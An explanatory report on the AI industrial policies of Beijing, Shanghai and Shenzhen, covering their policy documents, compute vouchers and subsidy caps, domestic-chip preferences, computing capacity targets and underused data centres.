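# Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen government programs for general artificial intelligence

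## What are these programs, and who issued them?

Since 2023 the city governments of Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen have published a series of policy packages to promote 通用人工智能, which translators render as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents, chose the looser "general AI" because Chinese writers who use the term usually mean a broadly capable system, not one that resembles human cognition. In practice the packages deal mostly with large models, such as those behind chatbots. These models have very many parameters, and developers train them on broad data and then adapt them to many tasks. The cities offer the companies that build them cheaper compute (computing power for training and running models), training data, investment, office space and customers.

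Most of China's AI industry was already in these cities. *Beijing, Shanghai, and Shenzhen Bring Out Policies to Support AI Sector* (Jin, 2023) cites a Ministry of Science and Technology report that traced most Chinese large language models to Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, the province that contains Shenzhen. Beijing alone had 1,048 core AI companies in October 2022, 29% of the national total, according to a city white paper summarised in China Daily's *北京:支持头部企业打造对标ChatGPT的大模型* (2023).

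### How city policy is made

AI policy in China tends to begin with a short statement from the top of the Communist Party, sometimes a single sentence in the summary of a meeting. The State Council, China's cabinet, and its ministries turn such statements into national plans. Provinces and cities then write their own plans, and city districts write further plans under those, usually with funding. Each plan generally opens with a list of the higher-level documents it carries out, so the links between them are easy to trace.

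The Shenzhen Municipal Government's plan for computing infrastructure, *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划（2024-2025）*, lists three earlier documents in its opening sentence: a 2023 plan from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, a 2022 opinion from Guangdong province, and an older plan of the city's own. Its title is the ministry's, "Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Infrastructure", with Shenzhen's name added at the front.

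At the district level, the plans offer companies money. Beijing Municipal Government's draft *北京城市副中心关于支持“人工智能+”创新发展的若干措施* covers the "sub-centre" in the east of Beijing, where the municipal government has moved its offices. It cites the State Council's opinion on AI+ (the national policy of spreading AI through the economy and public services) and two Beijing city plans. It offers local companies vouchers, which are capped subsidies that repay part of a bill for compute or data. The district also promises to recommend companies for the city's compute vouchers and the national ones, so three levels of government may support the same company.

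Richer districts go further. Zhongguancun Science City, the technology district in northwest Beijing, proposed up to 300 million yuan a year for compute alone in its draft *中关村科学城加快建设具有全球影响力人工智能产业高地的若干措施* (Beijing Municipal Government). In Shenzhen, the Qianhai Authority, which runs a special development zone, wrote AI measures to carry out two city documents. In Shanghai, the city and its districts jointly pay some of the subsidies under the citywide *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, 2025).

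Cities also seek help from the national government. In the 2023 draft of Beijing's main AI plan, the Beijing Municipal Science & Technology Commission's *北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）*, officials proposed a standing arrangement between the city and the national ministries and wrote that they would actively seek the ministries' guidance and support. The draft also put the vice-mayor for science and technology in charge of a task force across city departments. An official of that rank can make a finance bureau and a science commission work together, which is a large part of the purpose of a Chinese city plan.

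### What binds whom

Among the city documents, only local regulations (条例) are law, and both Shanghai and Shenzhen had one before the general AI packages began. Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress Standing Committee's *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022) passed on 30 August 2022 and took effect on 1 November. Its purpose is to promote the industry, and its chapters cover basic research, infrastructure, applications and support for companies before governance principles. Shanghai passed its Regulation on Promoting the Development of the AI Industry the same year. City officials cite it at the start of their later documents, including Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023‑2025年）* (2023), which sets out 11 measures on large models.

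The other documents in the programs rank lower. A city government or its departments issue measures (措施), implementation plans (实施方案) and action plans (行动计划 or 行动方案) without a vote in the local people's congress. These names are a poor guide to legal force. Measures tend to list kinds of support, while plans tend to add goals and dates, but there are many exceptions.

These documents instruct officials. The cover notice of Shanghai's citywide AI plan, Shanghai Municipal Government's *关于人工智能“模塑申城”的实施方案* (2024), is addressed to the district governments and the city's commissions, offices and bureaus, but not to any company. It directs them to carry the plan out conscientiously. Many of the numerical targets are not binding, even for officials. Beijing Municipal Government's *北京市“十五五”时期数字经济发展规划*, one of the city's plans for 2026 to 2030, labels each target either "expected" or "binding". Seven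 of the first eight are expected, including a fourfold rise in the number of tokens (the small units of text that models process) generated per unit of electricity. The one binding target among them concerns the energy efficiency of existing data centres.

A company that ignores a city plan therefore breaks no rule, but it forgoes the money. AI companies' binding duties come from national rules. The main ones are a security assessment and an algorithm filing, which providers must complete when their services could influence public opinion. City documents refer to these duties but do not create them. Under Shanghai's 2023 measures, for example, officials keep in regular contact with providers and give them compliance guidance so that they complete both procedures as required. A plan can still put indirect pressure on companies. The same Shanghai measures encourage developers to have their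 models tested at a city evaluation centre, and support state-owned enterprises and public institutions in giving preference to models that have been tested.

Drafts for comment (征求意见稿) are not binding, but they circulate widely and are easy to mistake for policy. Beijing consulted on its general AI measures for about a week, as Jiang reported at the time in *China's capital Beijing to provide state-sponsored computing resources to AI firms*. Wording can change between the draft and the final text. A heading in the draft of Beijing's implementation plan referred to breakthroughs at 卡点, "chokepoints", a word Chinese officials use for technologies that foreign governments can cut off. The issued version replaced it with the neutral 技术, "technology". The draft also included the goal that an early form of general AI should appear by 2025, but a draft goal carries much less weight than one in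 an issued plan.

### From ChatGPT to the Politburo

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Beijing's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology responded with a white paper, which it presented at an AI industry conference on 13 February 2023. In it, the bureau promised to support leading companies in building an open-source framework and a large model "benchmarked against ChatGPT", as translated in TechNode's *Beijing city government announces plan to support AI development* (2023). The bureau also promised to explore ways of governing AI safety and ethics. City agencies were opening up more of their data, including on taxation and urban management.

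China's national leadership addressed general AI in late April 2023, in one sentence of the official summary of a Politburo meeting. The Politburo, the 24 senior officials who lead the Party, called for attention to developing general AI, creating an environment for innovation, and guarding against risks. In *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Heide identified this as the first Politburo summary to promote general AI and took it as a sign of a shift in the leadership's views.

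The phrase "general artificial intelligence" had appeared in Chinese policy before April 2023. According to the Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American think tank, the State Council's 2017 national AI plan listed mathematical models and theory for "data-driven general artificial intelligence". This is broadly consistent with Heide's account that the 2017 plan and its successors rarely mentioned general systems. General AI had been one research topic in a long national list, and in April 2023 the Party's top leaders singled it out by name.

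The cities quickly adopted the Politburo's wording. The preamble of Beijing's measures, published about a month later, repeats the phrase on an environment for innovation verbatim and the phrase on risk with two words swapped, according to *植德人工智能月刊* (2023), a digest by the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. Shanghai's October notice repeats the part about innovation and explicitly ties it to general AI. Chinese officials borrow wording in this way to show that a local plan has backing from above, so the appearance of "general AI" in a city document is, on its own, weak evidence of what the city's officials believed about the technology.

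The dates also suggest that the push was not purely top-down. Beijing's bureau promised to back a ChatGPT rival more than two months before the Politburo met, so the leadership named and endorsed work that the capital's officials had already begun.

### The founding packages

**Beijing's** municipal government published two documents on 30 May 2023, at the close of the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference, as China Daily's *Beijing to establish AI innovation hub by 2025* (2023) reported. One is the implementation plan for 2023–2025, which aims to make the city a globally influential AI innovation hub. The other is a set of 21 measures on general AI for carrying out the plan.

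The implementation plan has 16 tasks under five aims: breakthroughs in key technologies, stronger foundations (chips, software frameworks, compute and data), industrial clusters, applications, and a good environment for innovation. It stresses self-reliance throughout, and Beijing Business Today's headline on the plan, *北京将推动国产人工智能芯片突破* (2023), was about domestic AI chips. The plan also sets the economic targets, which are a core AI industry worth 300 billion yuan (about $42 billion) by 2025, growing by at least 10% a year, and related industries worth more than 1 trillion yuan. By comparison, Jin puts the core AI industry in all of China at 508 billion yuan in 2022.

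The 21 measures fall into five parts. Three measures concern compute, three concern data, and five concern the technology of large models. The last of those five is headed "explore new paths to general AI", which in the city's summary covers general-purpose agents, embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other physical machines) and brain-inspired designs. Six measures each cover one field of application, from government services and medicine to self-driving cars. The final four cover supervision, under the motto 包容审慎, "tolerant and prudent", a stock phrase regulators use when they intend to give a new industry room to develop. One of the documents describes the need for compute as "urgent", which Heide took as a sign that American export controls on advanced chips were having an effect.

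Foreign readers mostly know these texts through the official English versions, which are shortened and in places misleading. The Beijing Municipal Government's English text translates 通用人工智能 as "AGI" throughout, although the meaning of the Chinese term is disputed. The Chinese heading of the part on technology, as Merits & Tree reproduce it, is roughly "systematically build a technical system for general AI, such as large models", so the drafters were treating large models as an example of general AI. The English heading instead refers to "Orderly AGI Development", a phrase with no counterpart in the original. Measure 21 is about the ethics of science and technology, which the English renders as "principles and codes of conduct in scientific activities". The English version of the companion plan, Beijing Municipal Government's *Implementation Plan for Accelerating Development of a Globally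 Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2023), omits the 300 billion yuan target and has only general language about clusters and rapid progress. Heide, who worked from the Chinese documents, also found interest in research on aligning models with human intentions, which the English texts do not mention.

Beijing issued two smaller documents in the same weeks. Earlier in May, the city and its districts jointly announced measures for large models in Zhongguancun Science City, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *ZGC Inno-tech Calls for Submission of Projects All over Globe for Competition* (2023). The city also launched a partnership plan for the general AI industry, enlisting 39 partners, including Alibaba and Baidu, to contribute compute, models, data, applications or investment, according to South China Morning Post's *Beijing enlists Chinese Big Tech firms Alibaba, Baidu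 to boost AI models*.

**Shenzhen** issued its action plan for 2023–2024 on 31 May 2023, one day after Beijing, and published it through the WeChat account of the city government's information office. The title promises "high-quality development and high-level application" of artificial intelligence and does not mention general AI. The plan has 18 measures in six parts. Three measures are on compute (a city platform, a hub for the surrounding region and platforms run by companies), two on research and products, three on industrial clusters, two on data and talent, and four on carrying out the plan (leadership, funding, atmosphere and safety supervision). The other four are on applications, where the plan is most specific, naming 26 uses in public services, city management and industry. *人工智能产业布局提速* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the spring's policies in the state-run *Economic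 Daily*, reports that on 31 May the city also released a first list of "City + AI" projects and announced a group of AI funds worth 100 billion yuan.

**Shanghai** was the last of the three cities to issue its own package. When journalists compared the cities' programs in June 2023, they listed a Shanghai policy on private investment, which invited private companies to help build data and computing facilities and extended an interest subsidy for AI projects to 2027. The city's own package followed on 20 October 2023 and covers large models, which it defines as large-scale pre-trained models. It was signed by the commissions for economy and informatization, for development and reform, and for science and technology, the finance bureau, and the cyberspace office of the city's Party committee. Cyberspace offices regulate online content for the Party, and the national one runs the filing system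 for generative AI services, so the signatories include a regulator as well as the officials who hand out the subsidies.

The 11 measures come in four parts. Two support model development and a testing centre, three supply compute, chips and corpora (text and other data prepared for training), two promote applications, and four deal with the business environment. The term "general AI" appears twice, once in the cover notice and once in a list of research topics, next to embodied intelligence and models for running a city.

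The three packages contain much the same measures but differ in emphasis. Beijing, with its universities and research institutes, gives the most space to theory and to alternatives to current models. Shenzhen, a manufacturing city, puts the most emphasis on getting products into use. Shanghai concentrates on the supply chain for large models, from chips to corpora. The number of measures is only a rough basis for comparison, since one line about a fund can matter more than ten about platforms.

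The programs are similar, as one would expect when several cities are responding to the same sentence from higher authorities. This similarity worried people at the time. Yang and colleagues quote Zhao Zhiyun, who headed the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, warning that localities might waste resources by building the same things. Zhao advised each to stick to its own strengths.

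### The successor documents

From 2024 the emphasis moved from building models to using them. That year, the Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform issued the *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)*, which takes "AI+" from the national slogan. Its stated purpose is to carry out both of the city's 2023 documents, and the city wanted it to produce three to five foundation models, 100 good industry models and 1,000 successful cases by the end of 2025.

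Four days later, Shenzhen released an action plan to become an AI "pioneer city" (*Shenzhen unveils AI action plan*, Shenzhen Daily, 2024). *Shenzhen, China's AI Pioneer* (Luo and Chen, 2024) describes what appears to be the same plan as 22 measures in six areas, issued by the city's industry and information technology bureau. Measures under the same "pioneer city" name came out in December.

The title of Shanghai's citywide plan of December 2024, 模塑申城, means "moulding Shanghai" and puns on the character 模, which is also used for AI models. The plan sets 22 tasks and singles out six sectors: finance, manufacturing, education, medicine, culture and tourism, and city management. It does not use the term "general AI". The application measures of July 2025 use it once, in a list of research topics. In Shanghai, at least, the main city documents had largely dropped the term, which the Politburo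 had highlighted in 2023, well before the spending declined.

Shanghai and Beijing have also issued narrower plans. The Shanghai Municipal Science and Technology Commission names five AI policy documents from 2025, on subjects such as cloud computing, open source and robots. One of them, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市加快推动“AI+制造”发展的实施方案* (2025), covers factories. Beijing has a plan for scientific research, which Science and Technology Daily's *Beijing Releases Policy for AI-powered Research* (2025) called China's first local policy on "AI for Science". It also has a plan for computing infrastructure, described in China Policy's *Beijing is stepping up AI hub ambitions*, and one for open-source software, described in Ratopati's *Beijing aims to achieve application of 100 industry-specific large models*.

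Beijing's 2023 plan ended in 2025, and the city presented its replacement on 5 January 2026. The new plan has nine initiatives and a target of more than 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry within two years (Xinhua, *Beijing targets trillion-yuan AI industry within two years under new action plan*, 2026; Wang, 2026). In July, the city issued measures on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. A machine-translated notice on the brokerage site Webull has "smart devices" in its title. This is almost certainly a mistranslation of the Chinese for "agents", since the text covers processors for scheduling complex tasks and cheaper inference (running trained models).

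| Date | Document | Issuer | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers 2024–2025 | Shenzhen compute infrastructure plan | City of Shenzhen | Expand data centres and the networks between them | Shenzhen Municipal Government |
| Covers 2024–2027 | Beijing AI compute infrastructure plan | City of Beijing | Merge scattered computing sites into large clusters | China Policy |
| 26 July 2024 | Beijing AI+ action plan | Development and reform commission, economy and IT bureau, science commission, Zhongguancun administrators | Put large models to work across industries and public services | Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform |
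| 30 July 2024; measures in December 2024 | Shenzhen "pioneer city" action plan, then measures | Industry and IT bureau (action plan) | Speed up AI products, applications and connected vehicles | Shenzhen Daily; Luo and Chen |
| 20 December 2024 | Shanghai citywide AI plan | General office of the city government | Build shared foundations and spread AI through six sectors | Shanghai Municipal Government |
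| 28 July 2025 | Shanghai application measures | Economy and informatization commission | Cut the cost of developing and using AI | Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization |
| 11 August 2025 | Shanghai AI+ manufacturing plan | Economy, development and state-assets commissions | Bring AI into 3,000 manufacturing companies in three years | Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization |
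| By August 2025 | Beijing AI for Science plan, 2025–2027 | Science commission and others | Build an industry around AI-driven research | Science and Technology Daily |
| 5 January 2026 | Beijing innovation hub plan | City of Beijing | Succeed the 2023–2025 plan and enlarge the core industry | Xinhua; Wang |
| July 2026 | Beijing AI agent measures | Development and reform commission and others | Promote AI agents and the chips that run them | Webull |
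| Runs to 2028 | Beijing open-source plan | Economy and IT bureau | Cultivate open-source projects and share tools and data | Ratopati |
| Covers 2026–2030 | Beijing digital economy plan | City of Beijing | Set five-year targets for the digital economy, AI included | Beijing Municipal Government |

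## How do the cities subsidise computing power?

Training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. Most young companies cannot afford to buy that many, so they rent them. The cities spend more on reducing this cost than on reducing the cost of data or of using finished models. Shanghai's 2025 measures allocate 600 million yuan to compute vouchers, twice as much as to model vouchers and six times as much as to corpus vouchers. The cities also help build computing centres and connect them so that customers can find spare capacity.

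### Who owns the machines

The computing centres have mixed ownership, and the chip supplier is sometimes among the founders. The government of Beijing's western Mentougou district, the state-owned technology park developer ZGC Group, and Huawei founded the city's first AI computing centre, which opened in February 2023 and runs on Huawei's Ascend chips and software. China Daily (2023) reported that the centre had already signed up 47 clients and offered a projected 248 PFLOPS (one PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations a second). The founders planned to expand it to 500 PFLOPS and eventually to 1,000, or one EFLOPS. The arrangement helps the district attract AI companies and brings Huawei customers who adapt their software to its chips.

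Construction of a much larger public facility, the Beijing AI Public Computing Platform, began in September 2023, and its first 3,500 PFLOPS came into service six months later. Beijing Daily (2025), the newspaper of the city's Party committee, reported that the platform had reached 10,000 PFLOPS by March 2025 and that more than 99% of training tasks finish. A single faulty chip can halt a job running on thousands of them, so the completion rate is a measure of reliability, but it does not measure how many of the chips are in use.

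Shenzhen also has a large public machine, Pengcheng Cloud Brain. In its December 2023 compute plan, Shenzhen Municipal Government promised to bring the machine's second phase into use to lower companies' costs, and to speed up approval of a third phase. For most other AI computing centres, officials wanted the market to lead and telecom operators to build. For small centres close to users, their approach was "government plans, companies build". But they did not leave everything to the market, and the July 2024 action plan included a new 4,000-PFLOPS centre that year, according to Shenzhen Daily's *SZ unveils action plan to boost AI development* (2024).

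Data centres need permission to use large amounts of energy, and Shanghai's 2023 measures promised qualifying AI centres a "green channel" to energy quotas. The measures also offered a reward to any company that had AI computing capacity running in Shanghai by the end of 2024 and let the city schedule it. In March 2025, the city explored an arrangement in which an investment fund puts cash into a project and a partner contributes compute in exchange for shares, as described in Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市关于促进智算云产业创新发展的实施意见（2025-2027年）* (2025), a set of opinions on cloud computing for AI. Such a deal could help a start-up that is short of cash, although its founders would give up part of the company.

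### How a city pools and schedules them

Beijing began in 2023, when the city's science and economic departments set out to create a "compute partnership" between Alibaba's cloud arm and the Beijing Supercomputing Cloud Center. The two suppliers would gather compute and offer it at a subsidised price. Heide read the documents as giving priority to large-model teams based in the city. Officials also planned to use machines in neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei, which Heide took as a possible sign that Beijing companies were already struggling to find enough compute.

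The later approach is a scheduling platform. Computing centres connect to it and report their spare capacity. When a customer describes a job, the platform assigns it to a suitable centre and meters the use. Shanghai's officials planned links of at least 100 gigabits a second between the city's AI centres. In 2025 they also aimed to manage clusters of 10,000 chips and schedule different makes of chip through one system. Shenzhen extended the idea to "compute enclaves", its planners' term for data centres in cheaper places such as Shaoguan, in northern Guangdong, and Gui'an, in the inland province of Guizhou. The plan limits network delay to 3 milliseconds for Shaoguan and 10 for Gui'an.

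Pooling has a physical limit that the plans rarely discuss. Chips exchange results constantly during training, so they normally need to be close together with very fast connections. A platform can match a customer with a suitable centre, but it cannot easily combine ten small centres into one large one. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, gives rough sizes in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025). Training a foundation model from scratch takes a high-end cluster of around 10,000 chips with a capacity measured in EFLOPS. A centre with a few hundred PFLOPS is enough for models with about ten billion parameters or fewer, or for running models that others have trained.

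Owners of computing power have reasons to stay out of a city pool, such as keeping control of prices and customers, so officials use subsidies to bring them in. Under Shanghai's 2023 measures, a company could claim a rental subsidy only for computing power in the city's scheduling system, so renting from an owner outside it cost more.

### How a voucher becomes money

Shenzhen's scheme is the best documented. In December 2024 the city set aside 500 million yuan a year to help local companies pay for developing and training models, according to Qin's *Shenzhen to Provide Financial Support for City’s AI Sector*. The main tool is the training voucher (训力券). *2025年度第二批深圳市训力券申请指南*, the Shenzhen Science, Technology and Innovation Bureau's application guide of October 2025, sets the voucher at up to 50% of a company's contract to rent computing power, or up to 60% if the company is less than a year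 old, and limits each applicant to 10 million yuan a year.

A computing company must get onto the bureau's supplier list before it can accept vouchers. The bureau's *2025年度第二批深圳市训力券“服务机构入库”项目申请指南* (2025) requires a national telecom licence, at least 300 PFLOPS of AI compute and a system that logs how much each customer uses. The bureau does not limit the number of suppliers. A company on the list cannot also receive vouchers, so a listed cloud company cannot use them to subsidise its own training runs.

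The customer then signs a contract with a listed supplier. Companies, universities and research institutes in Shenzhen qualify if they spend at least 500,000 yuan a year on renting AI compute. They submit the contract, audited accounts, tax records and proof that the project's leaders work full-time in the city. The bureau rejects any application that comes through an agent, and warns repeatedly about middlemen who charge companies for help with subsidies. After checks and a period of public notice, the bureau issues the voucher as a letter of approval.

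The city has not yet paid anything at this point. The customer trains its model and pays its own share of the bill, and the supplier accepts the voucher for the rest. Once the work is finished, the supplier claims the money from the bureau by submitting invoices, bank records, evidence of the computing and proof of what the training produced. The bureau's *2026年度第一批深圳市训力券兑现项目申请指南* (2026) gave suppliers one month in spring 2026 to claim for work finished as far back as July 2024. The supplier therefore in effect lends the city the value of the voucher, possibly for many months. A large telecom operator can afford this more easily than a small computing company.

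The bureau bases its payment on the final bill and caps it at the voucher's value. Suppose a company signs a 10 million yuan contract and receives a voucher for 5 million. If the job ends up costing 8 million, the city pays 4 million; if it costs 12 million, the city pays 5 million. A company can make one claim per contract, and unused vouchers expire. The supplier and customer must have no ownership ties, because otherwise a corporate group could rent machines to itself at an inflated price and collect half of that price from the city.

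Vouchers cover every stage of training, from the first run on broad data to later fine-tuning. They cover inference only when it is used to check the results of training, so they don't cover the cost of serving a chatbot to the public.

The terms became much more generous in the scheme's first year. The bureau's *2024年度深圳市训力券申请指南* (2024), issued that November, kept the same rates but set the cap at 3 million yuan for small and medium-sized companies and 2 million for larger ones. Three months later, Lin Yi, who heads the city's AI industry office, was advertising vouchers of up to 10 million yuan, according to Huanqiu's *深圳将发布人形机器人专项政策* (2025). That was five times the earlier cap for larger companies.

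Beijing's citywide vouchers are aimed at narrower groups. The conditions are in Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *算力券政策申报说明* (2026), and applicants must choose one of four routes:

- city-backed AI research institutes working on agents, embodied intelligence, AI for science or "world models" (systems that learn to predict how an environment behaves);
- projects on a national ministry's list, or in fields that two city plans support, with compute contracts of at least 20 million yuan;
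- open-source projects;
- models and agents that completed their official filing after 1 January 2026.

The second route has a minimum of 20 million yuan, forty times Shenzhen's, so it is for companies that already spend heavily on compute. The supplier must be fully independent of the customer, with no shared directors, shareholding or agreement to split revenue. Alibaba, for example, probably could not claim a subsidy for renting from Alibaba Cloud. Storage, networking and security services do not count towards the bill, and a company that already receives other city money for AI compute cannot apply.

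Reimbursement does little for a team that cannot pay its share in the first place. In 2024, officials in Haidian, the district that contains Zhongguancun, proposed paying in advance. In a drafting note for an "elastic computing laboratory", they offered an operator up to 27 million yuan for the first year to rent compute and run a shared pool. The government would bear the risk, since it would pay before any team had trained anything. At least 30 projects or teams a year would use the pool, and the district would decide on further funding after reviewing the results.

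### What a company gets back on a 10 million yuan bill

The subsidy caps differ even more than the rates do, so comparing rates alone can mislead. The table shows the most a company could receive on a yearly rental bill of 10 million yuan if it meets every condition and officials grant the maximum.

| Scheme | Highest rate | Cap per company | Subsidy on a 10m yuan bill | Bill at which the cap begins to bind |
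|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, 2023 | 10% | None stated | 1m yuan | – |
| Shanghai, 2025, standard | 30% | None stated | 3m yuan | – |
| Shanghai, 2025, small young company, one year only | 100% | None stated | 10m yuan | – |
| Shanghai, 2025, company in an AI cluster | 100% | 1m yuan | 1m yuan | 1m yuan |
| Zhongguancun draft, 2025, domestic compute | 50% | 20m yuan a year | 5m yuan | 40m yuan |
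| Beijing sub-centre draft, 2025 | 30% | 500,000 yuan a year | 500,000 yuan | About 1.7m yuan |
| Shenzhen, 2025, standard | 50% | 10m yuan a year | 5m yuan | 20m yuan |
| Shenzhen, 2025, company under a year old | 60% | 10m yuan a year | 6m yuan | About 16.7m yuan |

Shanghai's standard rate and the sub-centre's are both 30%, but on this bill the Shanghai company gets six times as much because the sub-centre's cap reduces its subsidy to 5% of the bill. The sub-centre's scheme, as drafted, is for small companies that apply existing models, and the subsidy would make little difference to a serious model developer. The Zhongguancun draft suits larger developers better, since its cap does not take effect until the bill reaches 40 million yuan and officials could relax it for major projects.

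The 100% rate in Shanghai's 2025 measures has no cap listed beside it, so on paper a start-up could have a 10 million yuan computing bill repaid in full. That seems unlikely, since sixty such companies would use up the entire 600 million yuan. The city and its districts share the cost, and the stated principle is to "subsidise early, subsidise small". Another article of the same measures offers companies in designated AI clusters compute vouchers of 1 million yuan at a rate of up to 100%, which is probably closer to what officials intend for a typical small company.

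The budgets also limit how much rental each city can support:

- At 30%, Shanghai's 600 million yuan would cover 2 billion yuan of rental, since 600 million ÷ 0.3 = 2 billion. If every recipient got 100%, the same money would cover only 600 million yuan of rental.
- At 50%, Shenzhen's 500 million would cover 1 billion yuan a year, if all of it went on vouchers. Fifty companies at the cap would exhaust it.
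- Zhongguancun's proposed 300 million would cover 600 million yuan a year at 50%, or fifteen companies at the cap.

Shanghai gives a total without stating the period it covers, so its funding may be less generous than Shenzhen's annual budget. All the subsidy rates are maximums. Under the 2023 measures, Shanghai officials set the actual rate according to the size of the computing cluster and the quality of the results.

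The Shanghai and Shenzhen terms are in force, but neither of the two Beijing drafts appears to have been finalised, so their rates are still proposals. In April 2026 the sub-centre's officials published another draft, *关于北京城市副中心支持数智创新OPC创新发展的若干措施*, for one-person companies, which a single founder runs with the help of AI. Its compute voucher has the same 30% rate and 500,000 yuan cap as the one in their earlier draft.

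### Export controls and the preference for domestic chips

In October 2022 the United States barred exports to China of the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. A year later it extended the ban to the slower versions that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers. Chinese developers could still use chips they already had, rent machines abroad or buy smuggled chips, but no city could plan years of growth around these sources.

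Shanghai and Beijing have gradually increased their support for domestic chips. Shanghai's 2023 measures supported local chip companies in testing their products at scale and promised to reduce the cost of making software work on them. That cost is a serious obstacle because most AI developers have written their code for Nvidia's software, and moving it to another make of chip takes engineers' time and can introduce errors. In April 2024 Beijing offered subsidies to companies that buy Chinese-made graphics processors for computing services, in proportion to what they invest, according to South China Morning Post's *Beijing to push subsidies for local firms to buy China-made chips*. By 2025 Shanghai had set a target for "independent and controllable" compute, in practice mostly domestic, to make up over 70% of the city's AI capacity by 2027. The city also offered to pay up to 10% of the cost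 of building it.

The Zhongguancun draft applies the preference on the demand side by offering a 50% subsidy to companies that use domestic compute. In the drafting note, officials said they were supporting compute to lower model companies' costs and advance domestic technology. These aims can conflict. If a domestic chip takes twice as long to do a job, renting it at half price saves the company nothing, and the company still has to adapt its code.

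Shenzhen's planners wrote of building a "self-controlled" computing base in 2023, and the city's 2025–2026 action plan supports chip companies in improving chips for inference and for devices, Laoyaoba (2025) reported. The plan also backs research on networking for very large clusters, which can partly make up for weaker chips by letting a company join more of them together. In September 2025, three Beijing city bodies endorsed a consortium of more than 30 companies built around this approach, with China Mobile and the server maker IEIT Systems among its backers. The consortium promotes "super-nodes", machines whose many chips are linked so tightly that they work almost as one. China Daily (2025) described its aim as a move from "national core" to "national application", where "core" is almost certainly a literal translation of 芯, the character for "chip".

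The export controls explain the cities' later steps better than their earlier ones. A city that could buy all the Nvidia chips it wanted would have little reason to aim for 70% domestic compute, or to pay half of a company's rent for using it. The shortage that Heide linked to the controls in 2023 is weak evidence on its own, since ChatGPT had raised demand for chips everywhere, including in countries that faced no controls. Interest in domestic chips also began before 2022. The Mentougou centre opened with Huawei chips only four months after the first ban, so its founders had probably chosen them earlier, and Huawei had been under American sanctions since 2019.

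Under its compute plan, Beijing should be able to build AI computing centres entirely from technology under Chinese control by 2027. China Policy links the plan to a push for self-sufficiency. Although the goal is sometimes taken to mean that all the city's compute will be domestic, its companies could meet it and still run many Nvidia chips.

### Capacity targets, and what the totals mean

Beijing has the clearest result. Its compute plan called for 45 EFLOPS of AI compute by 2025, and the city reported 60 EFLOPS at the end of that year, including 38 added during 2025, according to *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026), a notice on the city government's website. The new target is about 200 EFLOPS by 2027, more than triple the 2025 figure. Part of this capacity will be outside Beijing. Officials plan large clusters in Hebei and Tianjin, and supply routes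 from Inner Mongolia, Ningxia and the far west, China Daily (2026) reported. Building elsewhere makes sense where land and power are cheaper, but it makes "Beijing's capacity" a less precise term than it was in 2023.

It is harder to tell whether Shenzhen met its target of 25 EFLOPS of AI compute by 2025. In February 2026 Zhu Yun, a deputy director of the city's development and reform commission, gave a figure of 54.3 EFLOPS (Luo Yunpeng, 2026, *深圳去年人工智能核心产业营收约2200亿元*). That is more than double the target, but it includes machines "built and under construction". If more than 29.3 EFLOPS of it, about 54%, was unfinished, the city missed its target. Officials had labelled the compute target "expected", while the target for data-centre racks was binding.

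Shanghai's citywide plan of December 2024 set a goal of 100 EFLOPS by the end of 2025. Three months later, the economy commission added a goal of 200 EFLOPS by 2027. For comparison, Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) reports that all of China had 788 EFLOPS of AI compute in June 2025.

Beijing's total of 60 EFLOPS would equal about 60,000 Nvidia H100s. Each H100 has a peak speed of about 1 PFLOPS at FP16, a common format that stores each number in 16 bits. Huawei's Ascend 910B, a widely used Chinese alternative, is roughly a third as fast by this measure, so it would take around 180,000 of them to match that total. The real mix is somewhere in between and includes many kinds of older, slower chips.

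That estimate assumes FP16, but Beijing's announcement doesn't specify a precision. An H100 runs about twice as fast at FP8, which uses half as many bits, so 30,000 of them could produce the same figure. Shenzhen's plan sets separate targets of 14 EFLOPS for ordinary computing at FP32, 25 for AI computing at FP16 and 2 for supercomputing at FP64. Adding these up to 41 would be meaningless because the precisions differ. The plan's glossary equates one EFLOPS with about 2 million ordinary laptops, but doesn't say at which precision. On that basis the AI target would equal 50 million laptops, though some 25,000 H100s would meet it.

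The totals also don't show how the chips are grouped. A hundred centres of 600 PFLOPS each add up to 60 EFLOPS, the same as six clusters of 10 EFLOPS each, but according to CAICT's guide only the large clusters could train a leading foundation model. The totals are based on peak speeds, and training jobs usually reach well under half of the peak because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The cities also count chips that are switched off at their full peak speed.

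### Idle machines

CAICT, which normally promotes the industry, found in 2025 that use of China's AI computing centres was very uneven. It singled out construction projects led by local governments or state-owned investment platforms, which it said had yet to deliver their full value. This is fairly blunt criticism for a Chinese official report. In August 2025, Xiong Jijun, a vice-minister of industry and information technology, similarly called for compute to be used more efficiently and for localities to choose sites for it sensibly.

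The few available figures come from Deloitte (2024), a joint report with Alibaba, which has an interest in the results because it sells public cloud services. The report puts the use of computing resources at about 40% in public clouds, which many customers share, and at no more than 5% in private ones, which serve a single organisation. These figures cover computing in general, not just AI. The gap is still plausible, because an organisation that buys enough machines for its busiest day leaves most of them idle on other days.

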